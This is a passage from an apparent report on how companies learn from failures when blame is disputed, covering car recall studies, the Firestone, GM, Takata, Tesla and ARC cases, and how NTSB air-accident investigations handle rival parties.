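### Forced recalls and complicated crashes

A forced recall is one of the closest large-scale equivalents to holding a company responsible against its will. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) compared voluntary and forced recalls, using every recall by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. Voluntary recalls produced more learning, measured as a reduction in later forced recalls. Haunschild and Rhee attribute at least part of the difference to shallower learning after forced recalls. The effect also differed between carmakers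 with broad and specialised product ranges.

The number of forced recalls is an awkward measure of learning, because a carmaker that starts recalling cars before the regulator steps in will have fewer of them even if its cars are no safer. A company that recalls cars willingly may also have had better testing all along, in which case its attitude to the recall didn't cause the improvement. And some "voluntary" recalls are probably a response to pressure. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage affected voluntary recalls for severe faults, but had no such effect on involuntary ones.

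Later researchers disagree on how to summarise the carmaker study. Dahlin and colleagues cite it as evidence that forced recalls made future recalls less likely. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls* (2017) cites it both for a decrease in future recalls and for an increase. The comparison between voluntary and forced recalls is therefore safer to use than any general claim that carmakers learn to make better cars from recalls.

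Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) studied accidents and incidents at commercial airlines. As Dahlin and colleagues report, airlines learned more from accidents with complex causes than from those with simple ones, especially if they were specialist airlines. One explanation is that it is harder to stop the inquiry at "pilot error" when an accident is complicated. The study's method is close to the one that finds learning in random data, so airlines may have learned less overall than the study suggests. The difference between simple and complex accidents could still be real if the bias inflated learning from both equally.

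Blaming the person nearest the accident is convenient but often wrong. Dahlin and colleagues cite Charles Perrow's account of a re-examination of industrial accidents, which blamed operators for 30% to 40% of them rather than the original 70% to 80%. Vinit Desai's research, described in Fortune (2015), found that when a few people were involved in most of an organisation's failures, the organisation explained those failures more narrowly, investigated less thoroughly and made fewer of the changes that would have helped across the whole system. Retraining the clinic's receptionist would be a narrow fix of this kind.

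An accident can have five causes and still leave no doubt about who must fix each one, so complicated causes can help airlines even though unclear responsibility discourages individuals. Airlines also have help in working out the causes. Dahlin and colleagues criticise management researchers for mostly ignoring the regulators, insurers, equipment makers and others who investigate failures and suggest remedies. They argue that this leads researchers to overestimate how much companies learn by themselves. Without that help, several causes might give companies more to argue about. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, note that the evidence of organisational learning comes largely from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. It is less certain what organisations learn when failures are common and hard to explain, as they often are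 with new AI products.

### Denying a fault in public and repairing it in private

A person who privately blames bad luck has little reason to practise harder, but a company's lawyers can deny a fault while its engineers correct it. Liability rules can even encourage companies to do both, so a company's public position may be a poor guide to what it has learned.

CFO describes a study by Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens of companies' public explanations for poor performance between 1975 and 1995. Companies that gave internal, controllable and specific reasons had 14% to 19% better stock performance the following year than companies that blamed uncontrollable causes such as the weather. Accepting responsibility may lead to improvement, but managers may also find it easier to admit a problem they have nearly solved. Share prices also don't show whether the companies fixed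 their problems.

Unlike a company that blames the weather, an integrator that blames its supplier can demand a correction, inspect deliveries or buy elsewhere. The software firm in the clinic's case could insist that the model provider caused the accident and still start testing every model update before using it. Attribution research gives the most reason for concern when a company treats the other side's fault as beyond its control.

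The main studies differ in whether they could detect a repair that a company made quietly:

| Study | Evidence about blame | Measure of learning | Could it detect a quiet repair by a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues | Individuals' explanations | Individuals' effort to learn and improve | No |
| KC and colleagues | None directly | Fewer deaths | No, it measures surgeons' results |
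| Haunschild and Rhee | Whether the recall was forced | Fewer later forced recalls | Only if the repair prevented a forced recall |
| Haunschild and Sullivan | Complexity of the causes | Fewer accidents and incidents | Partly, but not who made the repair |
| Lee, Peterson and Tiedens | Companies' public explanations | Stock performance | No |

A researcher needs a company's public statements about a fault and its repair history for that fault to detect whether it denied the fault but repaired it anyway. If the company won't share the repair history, production dates can help. For example, if 8 in 10,000 parts made before March fail within a year, but only 1 in 10,000 made afterwards do, and customers use both groups in the same way, somebody probably changed the part in March, even if the company denied the fault in court. For an AI model, a researcher could run the same tests on versions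 from different dates, if the old versions are still available.

A study that measured only the failure rate of new products could count such a repair as a success, even though owners of the older parts were still at risk and the company had disclosed nothing.

Recalls that companies blame on suppliers would be a natural test of whether blame slows learning. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls* gives the example of the Peanut Corporation of America, whose contaminated ingredients affected about 3,900 products at more than 200 companies in 2009. The resulting outbreak caused nine confirmed deaths and more than 700 illnesses. The paper argues that companies have substantial incentives to learn from recalls, regardless of whether the defect came from a supplier or their own operations. That is plausible after such a visible disaster, but an incentive to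 learn doesn't show that companies learn equally well in both cases.

None of these studies directly measures a dispute between two companies. They don't compare faults that a component maker and an integrator argued about with similar faults they investigated together, or record whether the companies shared their logs. The newer work on surgeons and on news coverage has the same gap.

A better test would compare several integrators that bought the same faulty component, some of which blamed the maker while others cooperated with it. It would measure how soon each integrator learned the cause and protected its customers. The comparison would still need care, because the integrators with the worst accidents would probably be the most likely to sue.

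## What happened to recalls when carmakers and suppliers disagreed?

Car recalls leave public records of when a company heard about a fault, changed the part and told owners, so individual disputes can be examined more closely than in statistical studies of recalls. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It must then notify owners and offer a free remedy, even if a supplier caused the defect. The exception is tyres, which the tyre maker must recall even when they came with a new car, according to NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001).

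### Ford and Firestone

In the 1990s Ford sold many of its Explorer SUVs with Bridgestone/Firestone tyres. The tread and outer steel belt peeled off some of these tyres at speed, and the vehicle often rolled over in the crash that followed. By September 2001, complaints to NHTSA linked the tyres to 192 deaths and more than 500 injuries.

The failure began as a crack at the edge of the outer steel belt, where rubber sticks poorly to the cut ends of the steel cords. Over several years the crack spread between the two belts until the tread came away. Tyre makers slow these cracks with a strip of rubber called the belt wedge, and Firestone's wedge was thinner than the wedges in comparable tyres.

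Firestone blamed a combination of causes, including the Explorer's weight and Ford's low recommended tyre pressure of 26 pounds per square inch (psi). It also argued that the Explorer was unusually hard to control once a tread separated. Ford argued that the tyres ran hot, had small wedges and peeled apart too easily. The companies were partly answering different questions, because what makes a tread come off may not be what makes the vehicle then crash.

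Firestone held the best evidence because it received the injury and property damage claims, and its records included each tyre's identification number, which shows the factory and production date. In March 1999, after tyres failed in the Middle East, Ford asked how the tyres were performing in the United States. Firestone sent figures for tyres customers had returned and called the rate "extremely low".

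The companies then collected 243 tyres from 63 vehicles in the hot Southwest. NHTSA later established that they had cut open only seven and found separations in six. Firestone nevertheless told Ford in April 2000 that the survey had found no deficiencies. Ford was about to close its investigation when NHTSA opened one in May. Ford had been replacing tyres in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and South America, but didn't tell NHTSA until that summer.

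Some of the victims' lawyers didn't tell NHTSA about the pattern either, although they had known about it since 1996, Keith Bradsher reported in the New York Times in 2001. They feared that an investigation might find no defect and weaken their cases.

In August 2000 Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres and estimated that 6.5 million of them were still in use. The recall covered its older 15-inch ATX tyres, but only those newer 15-inch Wilderness AT tyres made at its factory in Decatur, Illinois. Ford and Firestone then disagreed about the Wilderness tyres from other factories. Firestone argued that a tyre was defective only if all the causes it had identified were present, and that some were missing from these tyres. NHTSA found that many of them had cracks near the shoulder, one of the causes Firestone had said was missing.

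In May 2001 Ford stopped waiting for Firestone and offered to replace all of the Wilderness tyres on its vehicles, about 13 million. The two companies ended a relationship of nearly a century that month, and Firestone asked NHTSA to investigate the Ford Explorer.

Ford and Firestone produced better evidence when they quarrelled openly than when they had cooperated. Ford first measured the tyres' temperature by imaging their surface. Firestone objected to the method and pushed a needle probe into each tyre after it stopped running. Ford responded by embedding sensors that took readings while the tyre was moving, which NHTSA thought was probably the most accurate method. Both companies' tests showed the disputed tyres running hotter than the Goodyear tyres that Ford had also fitted to Explorers.

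In February 2001, Firestone also published a report by an outside expert, and critics used the report's data against the company. Claybrook (2001), in *Firestone Report Reveals News Data Supporting Recall of Non-Decatur Wilderness AT Tires*, pointed out that customers had returned tyres at about the same rate whichever factory made them. Returns are weaker evidence than injury claims because customers return tyres for many reasons, but Firestone had itself relied on returns when it reassured Ford.

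The most useful comparison was between the Firestone and Goodyear tyres. For the 1995 to 1997 model years, Ford fitted Explorers with about 2.4 million Goodyear tyres and about as many Firestone tyres of the same size. Ford recommended the same pressure for both, but NHTSA counted 486 tread-separation claims for the Firestone tyres and one for the Goodyear tyres. The vehicle and its tyre pressure therefore can't have been enough on their own to cause the failures.

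The vehicle did matter, however. Firestone tyres failed more often on Explorers than on Ford's Ranger pickup, which was lighter and had higher recommended pressures. But NHTSA found that a tread separation was about as likely to cause a crash on an Explorer as on other SUVs, though it had limited data on the others. In February 2002 it refused Firestone's request for a defect investigation of the Explorer. NHTSA's head, Jeffrey Runge, said the Explorer's handling after a tread separation did not stand out among SUVs (The Auto Channel, 2002). Comparing the Explorer with other SUVs could not reveal a weakness they all shared. About 10% of tread-separation claims involving SUVs included a crash, compared with 2.3% for pickups.

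As NHTSA summarised them, Firestone's and Ford's root cause analyses did not mention a labour dispute at the Decatur factory. Firestone reported that the belts in Decatur tyres stuck together less well, and Ford referred to "unknown" manufacturing processes there. The economists Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas (2004) later compared failures by factory, production year and tyre age. They found that tyres made at Decatur during the mid-1990s dispute failed more often than those made there before or afterwards, and more often than tyres from other factories. Quality was especially poor when Firestone demanded wage concessions in early 1994 and when returning strikers worked beside their replacements in late 1995 and early 1996.

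The labour dispute may explain why Decatur's tyres were worse, but it doesn't explain why tyres from the other factories failed in the same pattern, only more slowly. Neither company had much reason to raise the dispute, because it would have reflected badly on Firestone's management and wouldn't have supported Ford's case against the tyres from the other factories. Krueger and Mas could study it because Firestone had given NHTSA its warranty data.

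In October 2001 NHTSA made an initial finding that two sizes of Wilderness tyre, made to Ford's specifications before May 1998, were defective when fitted to SUVs. Firestone announced a replacement programme the same day, according to Modern Tire Dealer's *NHTSA says Firestone tire replacement program satisfies its concerns* (2001). Firestone had thickened the wedge in new tyres in spring 1998, three and a half years before it agreed to replace the older ones, and called the change "continuous improvement". Ford widened and lowered the Explorer for the 2002 model year.

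The dispute also led Congress to pass the TREAD Act in October 2000, which created a system of early-warning reports. Since 2003, carmakers and tyre makers have had to send NHTSA regular figures on deaths, injuries, property damage and warranty claims, and to report safety campaigns in other countries. These rules cover what Firestone knew from its claims and what Ford knew from replacing tyres abroad. Most other component makers have to report only fatal incidents.

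### General Motors, Delphi and the unchanged part number

In the next major case, General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch, made by Delphi, that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Delphi reported in 2002 that the switch needed less turning force than GM had specified, but GM approved it anyway, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*.

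GM later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), Valukas found that GM warned dealers about the switch in February 2005 but did not warn customers directly. The next month GM's engineers presented two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. In November GM told dealers to advise customers to lighten their key rings, and offered an insert for the key.

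GM then improved the switch without telling most of its own staff. Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for it, approved a stronger spring and plunger in April 2006. The new version entered production some time after late June and kept the old part number. McSwain Engineering (2014) measured 9.24 newton-centimetres of turning force for a switch from a 2005 car and 17.57 for a new replacement part. The change was silent, like the model update in the clinic example, but this one removed a danger.

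The change made the old fault much harder to find. A GM investigator noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). When GM staff asked DeGiorgio in 2009, he said it hadn't, and the unchanged part number supported his answer. If all the cars had the same switch, it could not explain why only the older ones failed, so the switch seemed to be ruled out even though it was the cause. DeGiorgio later said he didn't remember approving the change.

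The shared part number also made old and new switches indistinguishable in dealers' stock. In March 2014 GM had to recall later models built with the stronger new switch, because mechanics might since have replaced it with a weaker old one.

Keith Young, a state police officer, had explained the failure much earlier. After a crash killed two teenagers in Wisconsin in October 2006, he worked out that the ignition had moved out of "run" and disabled the airbags. Senator Tammy Baldwin told the U.S. Senate in July 2014 that his report had reached both NHTSA and GM, and that neither had acted on it.

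A lawsuit eventually exposed the change. After a woman died in a Cobalt, her family sued GM, and their engineering consultant, Mark Hood, took two switches apart and compared them. Tim Murphy, who chaired the hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), complained that GM hadn't done this in more than seven years of investigations. Delphi confirmed the change to GM on 29 October 2013, according to a chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014). The chronology gives the date the new switch passed its approval tests, but lists the date it entered production as unknown. By contrast, NHTSA had been able to sort Firestone's tyres by factory and week because each carried a code.

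During those years, GM had not obtained from Delphi a fact that would have redirected the investigation, and Delphi may not have known why it mattered. The two companies had not been blaming each other. Accounts differ on how far Delphi cooperated after the recall. Its chief executive, Rodney O'Neal, told the Senate that Delphi had cooperated with GM's investigation and exchanged documents with GM. WardsAuto's *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist* reports that Delphi had refused to take part in Valukas's inquiry. Both could be true if Delphi handed over documents but refused interviews.

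The early-warning system did not identify the defect either. Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that GM had reported 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled models to NHTSA by the end of 2013. The campaign group argues that these claims were the largest source of information about the defect and that Valukas ignored them. Many of them may have had nothing to do with the switch, though. A total for a whole car model can show that something deserves attention, but someone still has to open the part to find the defect.

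GM began the recall in February 2014. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that it had started ordering hundreds of thousands of replacement switches almost two months earlier, before it told NHTSA about the defect. The emails that revealed this were not in Valukas's detailed report on the failure, published in June. He found incompetence and neglect but no deliberate concealment of what staff understood to be a safety problem. In a settlement filed with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to its regulator and had misled customers, and it agreed to forfeit $900 million.

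By then GM had acknowledged 15 deaths. Automotive Fleet reports 124, the number of deaths for which GM's compensation fund accepted claims. Delphi had to install three new production lines to make the replacement switches. By July 2014, eight years after it first made the stronger version, it had shipped just over a million.

The recall did prompt GM to look for similar faults. In June 2014 it recalled several Buick, Chevrolet and Cadillac models whose ignition could also slip out of "run" under a heavy key. WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain* reports that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, called it unacceptable to change a part without changing its number, but that another executive said Valukas had not looked for other cases. AutoInformed's *Delphi Ducks Senate Bullet over GM Ignition Tragedy* counters that the industry doesn't always change part numbers.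 If so, GM's experience was probably not unique, and other investigators may also have ruled out the right part because its number hadn't changed.

### Takata and the carmakers' joint tests

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate as a propellant. In some of them the propellant deteriorated with age and burned too fast in a crash. The metal housing then burst and sprayed fragments at the people in the car. These ruptures have killed at least 28 people in the United States.

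Honda began the first recall in 2008 with about 4,000 cars. For several years Takata traced the inflator ruptures to particular production errors, such as propellant left exposed to damp air. Each explanation suggested that only certain batches were dangerous, so each recall covered only those batches. When inflators from other batches burst, the companies had to expand the recall.

In 2014 several carmakers recalled cars only in hot, humid parts of the United States. That November NHTSA demanded a nationwide recall of certain driver's airbags. Takata refused, arguing that the evidence did not support one and that NHTSA had no power to order a supplier to recall original parts. The second argument drew on the division of duties between carmakers and suppliers, to which tyres had been an exception in the Firestone case. Honda expanded its own campaign nationwide without waiting for Takata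 to agree. NHTSA began fining Takata $14,000 a day in February 2015 for not cooperating fully, and in May Takata accepted that inflators in about 34 million vehicles were defective.

The root cause was still uncertain. Ten carmakers, including Toyota, Honda, Ford and GM, had formed the Independent Testing Coalition in December 2014 and shared the cost of an investigation. They hired Orbital ATK, which made rocket motors and therefore understood how solid propellants age. In February 2016 the coalition announced that the ruptures required a combination of three conditions:

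- The inflator used ammonium nitrate without a drying agent.
- It went through repeated cycles of high temperature in the presence of moisture.
- Its housing did not keep enough moisture out.

The first and third were features of Takata's design, while the second depended on where people lived, so failures clustered in humid regions. Together, they meant that many inflators that had not yet failed would become dangerous as they aged. A search for bad batches could not have revealed this, because correctly made inflators could deteriorate too.

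The carmakers stood to benefit from a finding against Takata's design. But Takata had paid the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany for its own investigation, and Honda had hired the engineering firm Exponent. NHTSA reviewed all three investigations and found their results consistent. In May 2016 it used them to add 35 to 40 million inflators to the recalls, which it scheduled by age and climate so that the riskiest inflators were recalled first. Carmakers needed years to carry out the recalls, partly because the industry couldn't make enough replacements.

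Carmakers needed tests that Takata didn't control, because Takata had given them false test data. It pleaded guilty to fraud for this in 2017. The carmakers pooled their money to pay for independent tests, which led to a public explanation of why the airbag inflators ruptured. Even companies that had seen few ruptures could use this explanation, but it came more than seven years after the first recall.

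### Tesla and Mobileye

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S in Florida drove under a lorry turning across its path, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplied the chip and software that interpreted images from the car's camera.

Mobileye responded that its current technology could trigger braking to avoid rear-ending another vehicle, but was not meant to react to one crossing the road. That capability was due in 2018. Tesla gave a different but compatible account, saying that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky.

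The companies announced their separation in July. In September Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, accused Tesla of "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", and Mobileye said it had warned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2015 about letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla rejected this account, saying it had always told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and that Mobileye was trying to stop it from developing its own vision system. The dispute made a private safety discussion public only after someone had died, and without documents that would let outsiders judge who was right.

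NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. That September, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which came from relying too much on Autopilot. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed, because it let him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. Tesla's system had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used Autopilot.

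The NTSB asked what would have prevented the crash, so it did not have to decide whether Tesla or Mobileye had described the component correctly. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, rather than rely on a warning in the manual.

Tesla had already changed Autopilot in September 2016, giving radar a larger role and locking out drivers who ignored repeated warnings. But in March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 drove under a crossing lorry elsewhere in Florida, killing the car's driver, Jeremy Banner. Autopilot was on, and this car did not use Mobileye's technology. The NTSB again criticised Tesla for allowing Autopilot to operate on roads it was not designed for. In 2020 the NTSB said that the other five carmakers had responded to the recommendation but Tesla had not. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about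 two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers, and a few months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was enough.

### ARC's inflators

ARC Automotive, an inflator maker in Tennessee, later made the same legal argument as Takata. NHTSA suspects that welding debris can block the opening through which gas leaves ARC's inflators, causing pressure to build until the inflator bursts. It has linked such ruptures to two deaths, one in Canada and one in the United States. In April 2023 it asked ARC to recall 67 million inflators. ARC refused, saying that the few ruptures were isolated manufacturing faults and that NHTSA lacked the authority to order a component maker to conduct a recall.

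That September, NHTSA proposed a formal defect finding for about 52 million inflators, and it revised the proposal in 2024. ARC and several carmakers opposed it. By early 2025, GM had recalled nearly a million vehicles, but NHTSA had not issued a final decision and most of the inflators remained in use. By 2018, ARC had added cameras to its production lines to find excess welding debris, a check that older inflators had not received.

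### Which disputes delayed repair?

Firestone, GM and ARC all improved new products long before owners of the older ones could get a remedy:

| Part | Improvement in production | General recall or replacement of older parts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone Wilderness tyres from outside Decatur | Spring 1998 | October 2001 | About 3½ years |
| GM ignition switch | Mid-2006 | February 2014 | About 7½ years |
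| ARC inflators | By early 2018 | None by early 2025 | At least 7 years |

An improvement doesn't prove that a company knew its older parts were dangerous. But the gap was much shorter for Firestone, whose largest customer was attacking it in public, than for GM, where few people knew there was anything to dispute. Ford and Firestone also investigated more after they fell out. They cut open seven tyres and did little to follow up while they were on good terms, but tested hundreds once they were in open dispute. NHTSA and the press had become involved by then, so the dispute was not the only reason for the extra testing.

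Arguments over the scope of a recall delayed repairs. Firestone kept defending the tyres from its other factories for more than a year after the first recall, and Takata resisted a national recall for about six months. These delays mattered less to drivers whose carmaker was prepared to act alone, as Ford and Honda were. Ford's offer of free replacement tyres was not a full substitute for a recall because, as NHTSA pointed out, owners are more likely to respond when a safety defect is official than when they are offered a free replacement, especially if the tyre maker insists that nothing is wrong.

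The Tesla dispute had less effect on repair because neither company's explanation required the change the NTSB recommended. Mobileye could say its component was never meant for the job, and Tesla could replace Mobileye, but drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic.

ARC's case lacks the kind of dispute between carmaker and supplier that produced evidence about Firestone and Takata. A carmaker that proved ARC's inflators were defective would have to recall its own cars first and then try to recover the cost from a much smaller company. The carmakers had a reason to agree with their supplier, so NHTSA had to build most of the case itself.

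## How do air accident investigators learn from companies that blame each other?

After an airliner crashes, a government agency takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. The airline, the aircraft maker and the parts makers then help examine them under its direction. The companies still blame each other, but they have to argue from the same evidence. When a car fails, the carmaker and its suppliers usually gather the evidence themselves, and the regulator gets involved later.

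### Who joins and who holds the evidence

The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, maintains. Under Annex 13 an investigation has one objective, preventing accidents, and does not apportion blame or liability, as SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* (2023) explains. The international pilots' federation gives the steps in IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026):

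1. The country where the accident happened secures the wreckage, appoints an investigator-in-charge and notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built.
2. Each of those countries may appoint an accredited representative, who can bring advisers.
3. If the accident has drawn public attention, the investigators should publish the established facts within 30 days.
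4. They send a draft of the final report to the participating countries, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time.
5. They include the comments they accept in the report and should append those they reject.
6. They publish the final report within 12 months if possible. Otherwise they issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

These rights belong to countries, so companies take part through their governments. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) says an accredited representative may visit the scene and examine the wreckage. Boeing usually joins an investigation abroad as an adviser to the American representative, and Airbus as an adviser to the French one. The foreign agency that knows most about an aircraft therefore works with the company that built it.

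The United States gives companies a more direct role in its domestic investigations. The NTSB, which investigated the Tesla crashes, has about 400 employees and handles about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency copes with this workload by borrowing experts from the organisations involved, which it calls parties.

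Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the investigator-in-charge chooses the parties to an investigation. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has a right to join an aviation case. Other parties must be connected to the accident and able to supply technical staff. Lawyers and people who represent claimants or insurers can't take part, and people directly involved in the accident can't either, where practicable.

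The airline must preserve the recorders and wreckage until the NTSB takes custody of them, and must keep its internal memos about the accident. The NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident has to tell the NTSB and hand over what it finds. Under these rules, a party can't choose its evidence as Firestone did when it reassured Ford after cutting open only a handful of tyres.

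The parties' experts work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. According to the guidance attached to the form they sign, NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, each group writes joint notes at the scene, and every member signs the notes before leaving. A member who disagrees with a passage still signs, but writes the specific objection next to it. The airline and the manufacturer thus have to agree on what a broken part looked like, or state exactly where they disagree, before they argue about why it broke.

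### What the parties may say

Parties to an NTSB investigation may not publish what they learn until the NTSB does. ISHN's *NTSB proposes changes in investigation procedures* describes a proposal in which the NTSB acknowledged that parties were unsure whether they could tell even their own colleagues. Since 2017 the rules have let them inform colleagues who need the information to fix a safety problem. A party must tell the investigator-in-charge before making any improvement that results. A manufacturer that wants to send a warning letter to other airlines must get the NTSB's approval.

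Once investigators have gathered the facts, each party may propose its own findings, probable cause and safety recommendations. The NTSB publishes these submissions alongside the factual reports. Its staff then analyze the evidence without the parties, and the board members decide on the cause at a public meeting where the parties can't address them. The public can therefore check the rival accounts against the evidence, which it couldn't do when Tesla and Mobileye argued in the press.

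In June 2024, Boeing broke the rule against parties publicly discussing an investigation. The NTSB was investigating why a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX that January, and a Boeing executive discussed missing paperwork and possible causes with reporters at the factory. Boeing also portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible, which the NTSB said was wrong. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to information from the investigation and barred it from questioning witnesses at the August hearing. Boeing apologised for the comments. Spirit AeroSystems, which had built the fuselage and was also a party, faced no such restrictions.

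The punishment took away Boeing's early view of evidence about its own factory, which was probably a bigger loss to the company than any fine the NTSB could impose. But it also excluded the participant that knew most about the factory's records from part of the discussion. The NTSB said it would subpoena any records it still needed from Boeing.

### What reaches the courtroom

Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of an NTSB report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The agency's regulation, eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, applies this ban to the report that contains the board's conclusions and allows courts to admit investigators' factual reports. A jury can therefore see the facts investigators gathered, but not the board's conclusions about the cause.

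Litigants still try to use investigation reports as evidence in court. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible. But the court struck out the NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

The rule gives companies less to gain from winning over the NTSB, because the agency's conclusion can't directly decide who pays. It also lets the NTSB name a "most likely" cause on evidence that might not satisfy a court. But the rule doesn't completely separate the investigation from litigation. Party representatives have to certify that they aren't there to prepare for litigation, but their employers may later use in court what the representatives learned. Victims' lawyers can't join the investigation, so they learn those facts later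 than the companies do.

### RAND's criticism

The NTSB depends on help from companies that expect to be sued. After several major crashes had stretched the agency's resources, its chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research institute RAND to examine it. In the resulting report, *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) warned that the companies taking part in an investigation, known as parties, have a conflict of interest. The conflict is most serious when an accident calls an aircraft's design into question, because the manufacturer then knows the most and has the most to lose. The report recommended strengthening the party system rather than abolishing it, with more help from independent experts in universities and government laboratories. It also recommended that the NTSB state causes more broadly, which would give the parties less reason to fight over a single sentence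 about the "probable cause".

The NTSB kept the party system, and in its guidance it defends the system as the most effective way to investigate major accidents, because companies know their own products and can start correcting them as soon as they learn of a fault. It also stresses that its own staff do the analysis. When the NTSB asked for comments on its procedures in 2012, it received five responses, from the pilots' union, an airline association, an engine maker and other labour organisations. They generally supported the party system, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable, because all five respondents are or represent organisations that the system allows to take part.

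Keeping parties out of the analysis doesn't fully resolve RAND's concern either. A manufacturer may not suggest a test that it suspects would embarrass it, and the NTSB's staff may not know enough to think of the test themselves. The 737 rudder investigation, which was under way shortly before RAND wrote, gives some support to both sides.

### USAir 427: the pilot or the rudder

On 8 September 1994, a USAir Boeing 737 approaching Pittsburgh flew into the wake of another airliner, rolled left and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people on board. The aircraft's motion implied that the rudder had swung fully left. But the NTSB noted that the flight recorder stored only 11 kinds of data, which did not include the positions of the rudder or its pedals. Either a pilot had pushed the left pedal and held it down, or the rudder had moved without such a command.

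Boeing's submission, which the FAA (2022) republished, compared three kinds of mechanical jam with an input by the crew. Boeing thought all four could fit the aircraft's motion. In favour of a crew input, it pointed out that the wake had startled the pilots and that the violent rolling could have prompted one of them to use the rudder, but it argued that the evidence was too weak to establish a probable cause.

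The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union, blamed a jammed valve in the unit that powers the rudder. It added that some such jams leave no marks, according to AVweb's *USAir 427*. The airline, by then called US Airways, also said in its submission that the crew had not caused the rudder to move. Each organisation's theory cleared its own product or people. ALPA's theory was also hard to disprove, since a valve with no marks would be consistent with it.

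The valve had one slide moving inside another, so that if one jammed, the other could still control the rudder. In October 1996 investigators chilled a rudder unit and pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it, and the outer slide jammed. A Boeing engineer who studied the results discovered that the inner slide could then travel too far and send the fluid the wrong way, which would move the rudder in the opposite direction to the pedal. A pilot who pressed the right pedal to stop a swing to the left would make the swing worse, and pressing harder wouldn't help.

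Boeing reported this and warned airlines within weeks, but continued to argue that the failure had not happened on flight 427. The discovery supports the NTSB's case for including parties in investigations, because it required detailed knowledge of the product. It would have been harder to make, or easier to conceal, if Boeing had run the tests alone.

A third 737 had meanwhile provided better evidence. In June 1996 an Eastwind Airlines crew briefly lost control near Richmond, Virginia, but landed safely, so investigators could question the pilots and examine the aircraft. The recorder data still fitted two explanations. In an August 1998 submission, ALPA acknowledged that Boeing could reproduce the flight by assuming that a pilot moved the rudder and a stabilising device was faulty, and that the NTSB could do so by assuming a valve jam. ALPA preferred the NTSB's explanation because the rudder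 had moved at the speed a jam would produce.

In March 1999, four and a half years after the crash, the NTSB concluded in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU* that the rudder had "most likely" moved against the pilots' command because of a jam. It rejected the idea that the crew had held full left rudder for more than 20 seconds until impact, in findings that the FAA (2022) republished. In 2001 the NTSB reached a similar conclusion about a United Airlines 737 that had crashed in Colorado in 1991, which it had been unable to explain at the time.

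Earlier warnings included at least 187 malfunctions of 737 rudder systems, most of them minor, listed in Boeing's records (Los Angeles Times, 1995). The FAA ordered airlines to install a redesigned valve in 1997, while Boeing was still disputing the cause. The NTSB then asked for a rudder system with a reliable backup and left the design to Boeing and the FAA. NTSB member George Black argued that extraordinary measures might be justified because the 737 was the most common type of aircraft (Los Angeles Times, *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*). In 2002 the FAA ordered a new rudder control system for the whole fleet and gave airlines until 2008 to install it.

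### Qantas 72: a repair without a culprit

In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when its flight computers twice pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. People without seat belts hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft landed safely, so investigators had the recorders, the crew and all the equipment.

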